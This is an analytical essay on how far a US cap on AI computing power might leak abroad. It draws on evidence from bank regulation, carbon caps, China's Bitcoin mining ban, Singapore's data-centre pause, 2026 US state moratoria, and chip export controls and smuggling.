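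Almost all of the lending that moved to non-banks was in term loans, which pay out the whole sum at the start. Non-banks bought about 70% of the term-loan stakes that banks sold. Other banks bought about 92% of the stakes sold in credit lines, which let the borrower draw money at any time up to a limit. Banks can supply cash on demand because they have insured deposits and can borrow from the central bank, while funds can do neither. How much lending the rule pushed to non-banks therefore depended on whether they could supply the product, even though similar companies bought both.

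Few of the loans went to non-banks owned by the selling bank's group. In Britain, by contrast, affiliated branches responded most. The difference probably lies in how far regulation reached. A foreign bank's British branch was outside British capital rules, but an American bank's regulators may still have been able to monitor its affiliates, so the bank had less to gain from selling loans to them.

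The new non-bank holders added a risk that had little to do with the quality of the loans. In the 2008 financial crisis, loans with more non-bank funding suffered larger cuts in credit, and their prices fell further. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the non-bank share before the crisis accounted for about 19% of the average fall in price. The damage was worst where the lenders were hedge funds and securities dealers, whose own funding could disappear quickly. Irani and colleagues do not conclude that non-banks made the loan market worse overall, because their entry may have brought cheaper credit and other benefits in normal times.

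Mortgage lending also moved to non-banks, whose share of new US mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied why in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). They compared places by how heavily four new burdens fell on local banks: higher capital requirements, tougher treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and the transfer of some banks to a stricter supervisor. In each case, banks lent less where the burden was heavier, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

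They then built a model of the mortgage market to separate the effects of regulation and technology, since many of the new lenders had also made applying online much easier. In the model, regulation accounted for about 60% of non-bank growth and technology for about 30%. Those shares depend on the model's assumptions, and I trust the local comparisons more because they rely on fewer.

Attributing all the growth in non-bank mortgages to regulation would overstate regulation's effect by about two-thirds. Similarly, Chinese AI developers would keep growing without an American cap, so only the extra growth caused by the cap would count as leakage.

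Non-bank mortgage lenders could also sell most of their loans to government-backed buyers soon after making them, which let them expand without much long-term funding. Few outsiders get that help, but other kinds of household credit have moved outside banks without it. Irani and colleagues cite research showing that German consumers turned to peer-to-peer lenders after capital requirements rose, and that some Americans switched from bank credit cards to finance companies after a law restricted how card issuers managed risk.

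### Prices and quantities

Capital requirements work like a price because a bank can lend as much as it wants if it pays for the capital. Other rules set a quantity, such as the maximum mortgage for a house of a given value. A cap on training runs is also a quantity limit, so it would be useful to know whether quantity limits push more activity to unregulated providers than capital requirements do.

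Cizel, Frost and colleagues compared quantity limits with price-based measures across advanced and emerging economies in *Effective Macroprudential Policy*, a 2016 working paper. They found that both reduced bank credit and that non-bank credit then grew, especially in advanced economies. Quantity limits restrained banks more and also caused a larger shift to non-bank credit.

A plausible reason is that a bank facing a higher price can still serve customers who are willing to pay it, while a limit on mortgage size turns away even borrowers who would pay more. Those borrowers are worth a lot to outside lenders. A developer who wants to exceed a training threshold would be in the borrowers' position, since no fee would make the run legal.

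However, more substitution does not necessarily mean a higher leakage rate. Suppose a price measure cuts bank lending by 40 and non-banks add 12, while a quantity limit cuts it by 100 and non-banks add 30. The quantity limit causes more than twice as much substitution, but the leakage rate is 30% in both cases, and total lending falls by 70 instead of 28. The 2016 result is therefore a reason to expect a lot of migration from a strict AI cap, but only weak evidence for preferring a milder one. Comparisons between countries are also less reliable than the British and American studies, because governments tend to impose such limits when credit conditions are already unusual.

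### The corset

The Bank of England used the Supplementary Special Deposits Scheme, known as the "corset", on and off between December 1973 and June 1980, after abandoning the direct ceilings it had placed on bank lending in the 1960s. The scheme imposed a price so high that it came close to a quantity limit.

The Bank of England set a permitted growth rate for each bank's interest-bearing deposits. A bank that grew faster had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, where it earned no interest. The fraction was 5% for a small overshoot, 25% for a larger one, and 50% for the largest.

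If a bank pays interest at rate r on a new deposit and has to hand over a fraction d of the deposit, it can lend only the remaining 1 − d. To break even, it must charge r/(1 − d). With interest rates at 12%, the break-even rate is 12.6% in the lowest band, 16% in the middle one and 24% in the highest. Few sound borrowers would pay 24% when others were paying about half that, so banks tried hard to stay out of the top band.

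The corset slowed the growth of the deposits it penalised and of sterling M3, the measure of the money supply that the government watched, which consisted mainly of cash and bank deposits. Its effect on borrowing was much weaker, because banks found a way to arrange credit without taking deposits.

A company that needed £1 million for three months could write a bill, a promise to pay that sum on a fixed date. For a fee, its bank guaranteed the bill, making it nearly as safe as a deposit. An investor with spare cash then bought the bill instead of making a deposit, and the company got its money. Neither the loan nor the deposit appeared on the bank's balance sheet, so the corset did not apply. Economists called this the "bill leak".

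The bank had still promised to pay if the company failed, so the activity moved outside regulation while the risk stayed with the regulated bank. AI developers could create a similar gap between what a rule measures and what it is meant to control. For example, a developer could keep its training run below a threshold, then make up the lost performance by using more computation each time the model answers a question.

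Banks gained a second way around the corset in October 1979, when the government abolished exchange controls, the rules that had restricted how British residents moved money abroad. A British saver could now deposit pounds with a bank's office in Paris or Luxembourg, and that office could lend them to a British company. The corset did not apply to the deposit. Within months the government announced that the corset would end, and it lapsed in June 1980.

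Much of the diverted business then came back. Sterling M3 rose by about 5% in July 1980, when the government's target for the whole year was 7–11%. Some of that jump had other causes, but it suggests that the official figures had been understating the growth of money and credit for some time. A regulator relying on those figures would have greatly overestimated how well the corset worked.

The corset also rewarded banks for growing early. The Bank calculated each allowance from a bank's recent level of deposits, so a bank that expected the scheme to return had a reason to take in more deposits beforehand. The proposed moratorium on AI data centres would similarly give developers a reason to finish as many as possible before the halt began, since existing centres could keep running.

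### From loans to computing power

Lending can move quickly. Banks sold corporate loans within three months of the Basel III surprise, and a foreign branch in London could take on a new customer as soon as they had agreed terms. Computing power moves more slowly if someone has to build a data centre abroad first, so a compute cap should be evaded less in its first year or two than a bank rule of similar strictness.

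Remote access removes much of this delay where foreign data centres have spare capacity. Those data centres are in roughly the same position as foreign banks' London branches, which were already open and staffed when British banks cut back. Existing foreign chatbots are too, up to the limit of their computing power.

The British leakage rate of a third is also hard to apply to a complete halt, because it comes from changes of a few percentage points in individual banks' requirements. The 173 branches had about £109 billion of loans, one-ninth of the roughly £988 billion held by the 104 regulated banks, and they offset a third of fairly small cuts. If the regulated banks had stopped lending altogether, the branches would have had to quadruple their loans to replace a third, and they would probably have run out of staff and funding long before that.

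The same arithmetic is less reassuring for AI. The United States receives about 72% of new AI computing power. If it halted new installations, replacing a third of the lost computing power would require the rest of the world to install 52 units for every 28 it installs now, or nearly double.

Capped firms could supply some of the money for that expansion. American banks seem to have helped finance the non-banks that took over their leveraged loans. Similarly, an American developer that could not expand at home would have cash, chips and expertise to invest in a foreign developer that could. It would also have a strong motive, because a stake in the foreign developer would let it profit from the work it had given up. A cap that limited only a firm's own training runs would not prevent such investments. Lawmakers could restrict them, and would know more about them than about most kinds of migration,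 because the investor would still be under their jurisdiction.

Vague wording could also weaken a cap. Banks barely reacted to the leveraged lending guidance until regulators clarified it, and then only the most closely supervised banks responded. Developers might likewise ignore the data-centre moratorium's undefined "at scale" test until a regulator or court set a numerical threshold. If few developers moved elsewhere in the meantime, that would not show that the moratorium was working.

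The pattern of which loans moved probably applies to AI better than any single leakage rate. Term loans moved to non-banks, while credit lines stayed with banks because only banks could reliably supply cash on demand. Routine AI services resemble term loans because many providers can offer them. Frontier training is closer to a credit line because it takes a very large cluster and a skilled team, which few outsiders have. That advantage may not last as long as the banks' advantage, because a foreign developer with enough chips and time can build a larger cluster, whereas a fund cannot give itself deposit insurance.

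The corset suggests that this kind of advantage can depend on a separate policy. While exchange controls lasted, they kept most British savings within reach of British rules, and lending escaped the corset mainly through domestic channels. Controls on exporting and renting out chips could do the same for an American compute cap by keeping the hardware away from places without a cap. If a later government relaxed those controls to help American chip makers, the cap could lose much of its effect even if its text stayed the same.

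## What happened when emissions, cryptocurrency mining and data centres were limited in one place

Limits on power plants, mining machines and data centres are a better guide than limits on bank lending to how computing would move to escape a cap. This physical equipment needs land and electricity, whereas a bank can move a loan by signing a contract.

### Power plants and factories

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped carbon emissions from power plants in a group of north-eastern US states since 2009. Plants there need a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and the states issue a limited number. Plants in states such as Ohio and West Virginia need no permits, but they supply a grid that also serves some capped states.

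Using detailed records of electricity generation and transmission, Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found that the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) led coal plants in the capped states to generate less and gas plants in the surrounding region to generate more, even though complying with the cap was cheap. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, put the leakage rate implied by these results at about 50%.

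Emissions leaked less than electricity generation did, because gas is cleaner than coal. If a coal plant inside the cap emits one tonne per megawatt-hour and a gas plant outside emits 0.4, moving 100 megawatt-hours of generation from the coal plant to the gas plant cuts emissions by 100 tonnes inside and adds 40 outside. The leakage rate for emissions is 40%, although all of the generation moved. *Beneficial Leakage* (Fell and Maniloff, 2015), an earlier draft of the study, estimated that about a quarter of the apparent emission cuts leaked, but that the shift to cleaner plants lowered the two regions' combined emissions by a further 1%. The equivalent for AI would be work moving to developers who are more careful than those a cap restrained, which is possible but hard to count on.

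California tried to prevent this kind of leakage. It imports about a third of its electricity, so its carbon market, which began in 2013, also makes importers pay for the emissions of the plants they buy from. Importers can respond by rearranging contracts. For example, a hydroelectric dam that used to supply Oregon can sell its power to California instead, while a coal plant that used to supply California sells to Oregon. California's recorded emissions then fall, but both plants run as before.

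Lo Prete and colleagues estimated California's leakage in two ways. A simulation of the western grid predicted a leakage rate of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. A comparison of western power plants with similar plants elsewhere in the country was consistent with rates from 41% to 218% in 2013 and from 17% to 177% in 2016. The ranges from the second method are too wide to show whether the cap achieved most of its apparent cuts or increased total emissions.

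Cloud companies could rearrange their contracts in the same way. If a law allowed only licensed data centres to serve American customers, a company could serve those customers from its licensed sites and everyone else from its unlicensed ones, without changing the total amount of computing it ran.

Studies of the European Union's carbon market, which started in 2005 and covers about 40% of the EU's emissions, have mostly found much less leakage. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, examined 1,122 multinationals that reported their emissions by region between 2007 and 2014, including 261 regulated by the carbon market. If the regulated companies had moved production abroad to avoid the rules, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than at the other companies. It did not, and the economists could rule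 out a leakage rate above 14%.

The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe. One explanation is that they developed cleaner processes for their European plants and then used them everywhere. Another is that permits raised their overall costs, so they sold less worldwide. The first could happen with AI if a law made developers build better safety tests, since they would probably use those tests in their foreign offices too.

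The European result offers little reassurance, for two reasons. Permits were cheap for most of those years, and governments gave many away free to the industries most likely to leave. The study also looked only at shifts within companies, so it would have missed a European steelmaker losing customers to a Turkish one. Evidence on trade partly fills that gap. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* pools three studies of trade in goods and finds an average effect indistinguishable from zero. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD paper covering 140 countries, looks at cement and steel, where leakage should be relatively high, and estimates that trade offset about 13% of the emission cuts.

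More recent research did find leakage within multinationals. London Business School's *Plugging carbon leakage* describes a study that tracked emissions around nearly 16,000 African subsidiaries of large companies from 2010 to 2019. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries rose by about 2.4% more than those around German-owned ones. The effect was stronger in countries with weaker environmental rules. But African emissions are low, and Marcel Olbert, one of the study's economists, points out that a 2% cut in Germany matters far more than a 10% rise in Kenya. The finding is therefore compatible with a low leakage rate.

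Electricity production moved to unregulated places much more than steel or cement production did because it is easier to move. A megawatt-hour from Ohio is the same as one from Maryland, power lines already connect the two states, and a plant in Ohio may be idle. Grid operators can switch between the two within the hour. A steelmaker has to ship a heavy product, and moving production means abandoning a furnace built to last for decades.

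Companies can more easily change where they build next. Outside the electricity sector, the strongest evidence of leakage in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* comes from studies of investment, which found that companies under carbon caps opened more subsidiaries in places without caps. This happened even in China's pilot carbon markets, where the average price was only about $5 a tonne. Most of these studies count subsidiaries or investments, so they show the direction of the movement better than its size.

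AI computing could move to unregulated places in both ways. Renting idle chips abroad resembles buying electricity from Ohio. Building new data centres abroad resembles the shift in investment and would be harder to reverse than renting.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners, like AI developers, fill warehouses with specialised chips and run them day and night. Their machines guess numbers, and the miner who first finds a valid one adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns newly created coins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses its machines make each second.

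China had about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. This decline came before the government cracked down on mining in June 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). By July, China's recorded share was zero.

Miners quickly moved their machines to other countries. The global hashrate roughly halved between May and July 2021 but returned to its earlier level by about the end of the year. The United States gained the most, as its share rose from about 17% in April 2021 to 37.84% in January 2022, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Kazakhstan's share more than doubled to 18% by August, then fell to 13% as its power grid came under strain.

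These figures give a rough leakage rate of 100%. If the total in April 2021 was 100 units, China had 46 and the rest of the world had 54. In January 2022 the total was back at 100, with China at 21 and the rest of the world at 79, so the rest of the world gained the 25 units that China lost. The true rate was probably lower, because some of that growth would have happened without the ban. Miners were already leaving China, and Bitcoin's price reached a record in November 2021.

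Bitcoin's leakage rate was still bound to be high because of how the network pays miners. In 2021 it created about 900 new coins a day, however many machines were running. When half the machines shut down, each remaining machine soon earned about twice as many coins, which gave miners a reason to add more. The same incentive exists in AI but is weaker. If a cap makes computing power scarce, its price rises and providers outside the cap have a reason to build more, but some customers use less because of the higher price. Bitcoin has no such customers, so its leakage rate is closer to an upper limit for AI than to a forecast.

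Many Chinese miners never left. Forkast reports that China's measured hashrate jumped in September 2021, after two months at zero, to 30.47 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. By January the country was again the world's second-largest miner, and Cambridge Judge Business School put its share at 21.11%. Nobody could have shipped that many machines back and restarted them in a month. The Cambridge figures rely on mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, to report where their members connect from. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners probably hid behind foreign internet addresses until they thought it was safe to stop. If so, part of the measured fall to zero never happened, and some of the apparent growth elsewhere that summer was really in China.

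AI developers would find it harder to hide than cryptocurrency miners would. Miners can scatter their machines among small sites, since each machine works on its own and needs only a slow internet connection. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so developers usually put thousands of them in one place, where they draw as much power as a town. Running a finished model for customers takes much smaller groups of chips, which would be easier to hide.

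The ban probably made Bitcoin dirtier. Chinese miners had used a lot of hydropower, particularly during the rainy season in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many of their machines ended up running on coal power in Kazakhstan or gas power in the United States. The Cambridge researchers cited evidence that the ban had worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint, according to Digital Money Box's *New Data Shows China Still Controls 21% Of The Global Bitcoin Mining*. In 2022, the data scientist Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated that each unit of electricity used for mining produced about 17% more carbon dioxide in August 2021 than the 2020 average.

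That is an average for the whole network. If half the machines moved and the rest were unchanged, the half that moved must have become about 34% dirtier. The ratio of outside to inside harm, k, would then be 1.34, and leakage above 75% would make total emissions higher than before the ban. Leakage that high is plausible for Bitcoin. But China's government also wanted to reduce financial speculation and the country's electricity use, and the ban looks better by those measures.

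### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Its existing ones used about 7% of the country's electricity, and the small island had little room for more power plants. The government ended the pause in January 2022 but kept tight control. Its first round of approvals, announced in July 2023, gave four applicants about 80 megawatts in total.

Johor, the Malaysian state joined to Singapore by a one-kilometre causeway, had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. Within about three years it had well over 1,000 megawatts, counting sites under construction or still being planned. It could offer land, cheaper power and a network connection to Singapore with a delay of about a thousandth of a second. This growth does not by itself show that Singapore's pause created Johor's industry.

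The timing and size of the boom suggest that the pause explains only part of it. Johor grew fastest after the pause had formally ended, when ChatGPT's success had companies everywhere looking for data-centre space. Singapore's data centres, built over decades, total about 1,400 megawatts. Singapore would have had to expand very quickly to absorb everything that developers planned in Johor, and it did not have the electricity. Some of those projects would have gone to Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand even without the pause.

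However, projects that left Singapore after the three-year pause should count too. Developers who saw Singapore release 80 megawatts in 2023 knew that capacity was still limited, and they could serve the same customers from Johor. Singapore probably determined where in Malaysia many of the data centres went, even if worldwide demand determined how many there were. To estimate a leakage rate, economists would need to know how much capacity Singapore would have approved without the pause and how much of Johor's capacity serves customers who would otherwise have used data centres in Singapore.

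Growth elsewhere in Malaysia helps to show how much would have happened anyway. In May 2024 Google announced a $2 billion investment that included its first Malaysian data centre, near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore. According to Google Cloud's *Advancing Malaysia Together* (2024), the new cloud region would serve large companies, start-ups and public bodies, and meet their requirements on where data is stored. That would have been a reason to build in Malaysia whatever Singapore did. Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia* reports that Malaysia now has more than half of the capacity being built in a group of countries that also includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam. It lists cheaper land, available power and tax incentives among the causes.

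Malaysia has since developed the same concerns as Singapore. Its parliament heard that data centres could account for a third of the country's energy use by 2035, and the government now approves projects only after checking that there is enough electricity and water. Leakage can slow in this way when the harm is local, because the new host country suffers it. Leakage is less likely to slow when the harm comes from a dangerous AI model, which the host country may not notice or may regard as everyone's problem.

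### American limits in 2026

In the United States, towns and counties began restricting data centres before the states did. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium by executive order in July 2026, S&P Global reports. The moratorium lasts a year and covers new "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use. Maine had come close in April, but its governor vetoed a moratorium bill because it lacked an exemption for a project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

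Texas followed on August 3. Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause that would last until regulators had audited the state's data centres, with no fixed end date, according to The New Republic. Slade, Stockton and colleagues describe it in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* as a halt to new connections to the power grid, which might not stop a developer with its own gas turbines. Abbott had previously encouraged data centres to come to Texas. He lost the election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised an immediate moratorium on approvals and construction.

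Voters also decided dozens of local measures, and nearly all the results went against data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in ten states on November 3, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects are approved, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* describes data-centre measures in the midterms as "comprehensively defeated", but the writer probably meant that the data centres lost.

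Other totals differ mainly because they cover different periods or stop at different points in the count. Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections, includes measures from earlier in the year and had recorded four by August 11, all favouring limits (Ballotpedia, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that Ballotpedia's November 4 tally was 46 out of 47.

The new limits vary a lot in strictness. Only some are bans or complete halts, although Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the successful measures that way. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio voted for outright bans by about three to one. Many other places chose a temporary pause, sometimes of 180 days, or a ceiling on power use, typically 25 megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable because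 they will face less new competition and can charge higher rents.

It is uncertain how much construction these limits affect. In *Data center diaspora*, Sunnucks reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned US data centres. He also quotes Stanislav Kazanov, a consultant at the software company Innowise, who says that 26% of a planned 633 gigawatts, or about 165 gigawatts, is in states where the incoming governor wants an immediate halt. But developers often apply for several sites and build on only one, so much of that capacity would not have been built even without a halt.

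Kazanov expects developers of displaced projects to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power supply before they leave the country. Some developers are already talking about expanding existing campuses instead of fighting for new ones. A town's ban may therefore have a leakage rate close to 100% if the next county wants the project, with hardly any change in the national total. As more states impose limits, developers will have fewer domestic alternatives, and foreign sites will become more attractive.

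Google seemed to provide an example on November 4, the day after the election, when it announced that it would spend $15 billion on data centres and related projects in Malaysia. *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the company will build new campuses in the states of Selangor and Negeri Sembilan and expand its existing one in Selangor. There was some confusion about the location because Google has another project of that size in India. The Russian news report *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026) mentions that the Indian project has caused protests over water.

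Neither project is good evidence of migration. Several campuses, a reservoir and a gigawatt of clean energy take a long time to plan, and the Malaysian investment extends a programme that Google began in 2024, two years before New York's moratorium. Better evidence would be a company giving up a particular American site after the limit took effect, then building similar capacity abroad that it had not already planned. The Reuters report mentions no abandoned American site.

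Many of the other supposed examples also came too early to be responses to the state limits that began in July 2026. The New Republic argues that AI companies may move to Latin America to escape American opposition, and lists some large investments there. But Google announced its data centre in Uruguay in 2024, and the US company CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in Mexico in September 2025. A large data centre usually takes at least a year or two to plan and build, so almost none that opened abroad in 2026 can be a response to those limits.

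The better evidence so far is about intentions. Sunnucks reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it was looking for data centres around the world to reduce the risk of relying on the United States. Arnold Platz, who runs a Hungarian technology recycling company, calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus". President Trump takes the possibility of companies moving abroad seriously enough to have threatened to tax or ban American companies' overseas data centres.

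Foreign sites could not quickly replace all the data-centre capacity that American states might block. The data centres planned in Malaysia, one of the busiest markets in Asia, come to a little over 6 gigawatts, less than 4% of the 165 gigawatts that Kazanov mentions. Even if only a tenth of that American capacity would have been built, Malaysia would have to nearly quadruple its plans to replace it. Several countries together could build more, but opposition is growing in some of them. In October a Finnish regulator stopped work at two Google sites until the company completed environmental assessments, and residents of Querétaro, the centre of Mexico's data-centre industry, blame the industry for blackouts and water restrictions.

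### What ties a data centre to a place

AI computing power was very concentrated before any of these limits. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found that in October 2023 six of the largest American and Chinese cloud companies rented out AI chips in 101 "cloud regions", or clusters of data centres, across 30 countries. Nine of these regions offered the H100, then the best chip for training. Eight of the nine were in the United States and the other was in the Netherlands.

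Most of the other countries had older chips, better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. The count leaves out Google's own chips and private clusters such as Meta's, and the best chips have spread much further since 2023. But the count suggests that the capacity to run models spreads around the world more easily than the capacity to train them.

Export controls explain why China had no H100 regions, but not why Japan had none. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips reach American data centres first because Nvidia's sales network is strongest there, and that the customers who want to train large models are there too. Once a company has built large clusters for those customers, adding to them is cheaper than starting again elsewhere.

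For AI companies, the availability of electricity matters more than its price. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around $860 at seven cents each. The chip sold for $25,000 or more when it was new. An AI company would rather pay twice as much for power than leave its chips unused for a year, so it looks for places that can connect a large site soon. Bitcoin miners spend a much larger part of their budget on electricity, which is why they move around the world for cheap power.

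Most of the money in an AI data centre goes into equipment that the owner could ship elsewhere, although the buildings and power connections have to stay. A strict enough cap could therefore send used chips abroad as well as new ones, if export rules allow it. Staff are a smaller obstacle, because researchers can run a training job from another continent and only the technicians need to be on site. The largest American companies can also pay for construction almost anywhere.

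Some data centres can't easily move because they need to be near their customers. Thomas Anglero, who heads the Norwegian AI company MerkabaPhi, told Sunnucks that Anthropic and OpenAI need American data centres to serve Americans because distance slows replies. It does, but often by too little to matter. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from Virginia to Kuala Lumpur and back takes at least 0.15 seconds, and about a quarter of a second along real cables. Someone waiting ten seconds for a chatbot to answer a hard question would not notice that delay, but someone talking to a voice assistant would. So would the user of an AI agent that has to send 200 requests one after another, since the delays would add up to 50 seconds. Mexico is close enough to American users to avoid most of the delay.

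Privacy laws can do more than the need for speed to keep computing in a country. Banks, hospitals and governments often have to keep personal data in their own country or meet strict conditions before sending it abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, compared data-centre openings in 158 countries before and after governments adopted data-transfer rules at least as strict as the EU's. They found no response in most countries, but openings rose by about a third in countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers.

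The increase was larger where electricity was cheap, so a data law seems to attract data centres only to places that already suit them. The economists also found no effect on cryptocurrency mines, which handle no personal data. This makes it less likely that the countries were just becoming more attractive to all data centres. A country with strict data laws could therefore keep some AI services at home even under a cap that drove other computing abroad.

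Training has few of these ties to customers. Nobody is waiting for a reply, and the data is easy to send. The training text for Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 60 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit commercial connection can carry in about 13 hours. The finished model is less than one terabyte and would take about 11 minutes to send back. Kazanov therefore expects training to leave the United States sooner than services for American users, and names Malaysia, India, Canada and Mexico as possible destinations.

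But a large training run needs a lot of power in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, which is harder than using one and still requires large sites. Services are easier to divide, because each customer's request can go to any site with room. A country therefore needs hundreds of megawatts that it can supply soon to take over American training, but it can start taking over services with a few small buildings.

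Local limits on the size of data centres restrict large training runs more than chatbot services. With H100s, a site at the common 25-megawatt ceiling could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 16 days, but a run 50 times as large would take more than two years. Its developer would have to find a bigger site or use newer chips that do more computation with the same power. A company that runs chatbots could stay and open several sites, each just under the ceiling.

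## What US chip export controls show about moving computing power

American limits on data centres are too new to show where computing power goes when one place restricts it. US controls on AI chip exports began in October 2022, so Chinese developers have had four years to find other sources. The controls have kept the best chips from China, while buyers in most other countries could still get them. A Chinese developer has therefore been in roughly the position of an American developer under a domestic compute cap, because it wanted more computing power than it could lawfully install at home and could find it in nearby countries.

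The controls have a different purpose from an AI cap, however. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to restrict China's ability to modernise its military, not to reduce the risks of AI in general. Nvidia could sell a chip in Texas if it could not sell it in Shanghai, so while chip factories were running at full capacity, the controls may not have lowered the world's total computing power.

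Supporters judge the controls by the size of the American lead over China, which some see as a condition for slowing AI development at home. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI only by as much as they lead China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

Export controls and a domestic cap also differ in enforcement. Chinese developers are outside American jurisdiction, and selling a restricted chip is not illegal inside China. The American government could forbid its own developers to rent chips abroad and could inspect their accounts, so a domestic cap should be harder for the capped firms to evade.

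### Chips just under the limit

The first way around the controls was to sell chips that complied with them. The 2022 rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections between chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 does as much arithmetic as an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply count by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the model behind much of its reputation for efficiency.

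BIS restricted both chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but can move data in and out of memory very quickly. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before BIS required a licence in April 2025. Measured by arithmetic power alone, those chips amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models, so counting in H100-equivalents understates what China gained.

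Chips like the H800, which fell just below the export-control limits, are similar to training runs that stop just below a FLOP threshold. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond to the H800, and the chips that had reached China by then stayed there.

The United States lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip itself. In January 2026, BIS began considering sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). Few if any H200s seem to have arrived. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Nvidia said in November it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

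### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed estimate of illegal imports. It estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. It is also about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

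Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity twice. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The result was about 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

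The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the quantity each one handles in a year, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller. This gave about 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI gave the lower estimate more weight when combining the two, but the resulting median is still close to the higher one because both distributions have a long tail of very large values, and averaging random draws from them pushes the median up.

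Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators knew of 200,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

The known cases are also few, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other comes from press reports about chips missing from data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Both were still allegations when Epoch AI made its estimate, which allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China.

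Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation.

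The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the think tank's method for its market estimate. The estimates are also sensitive to new evidence. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap covers only one route and could exist for reasons other than smuggling, but it makes a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands more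 believable.

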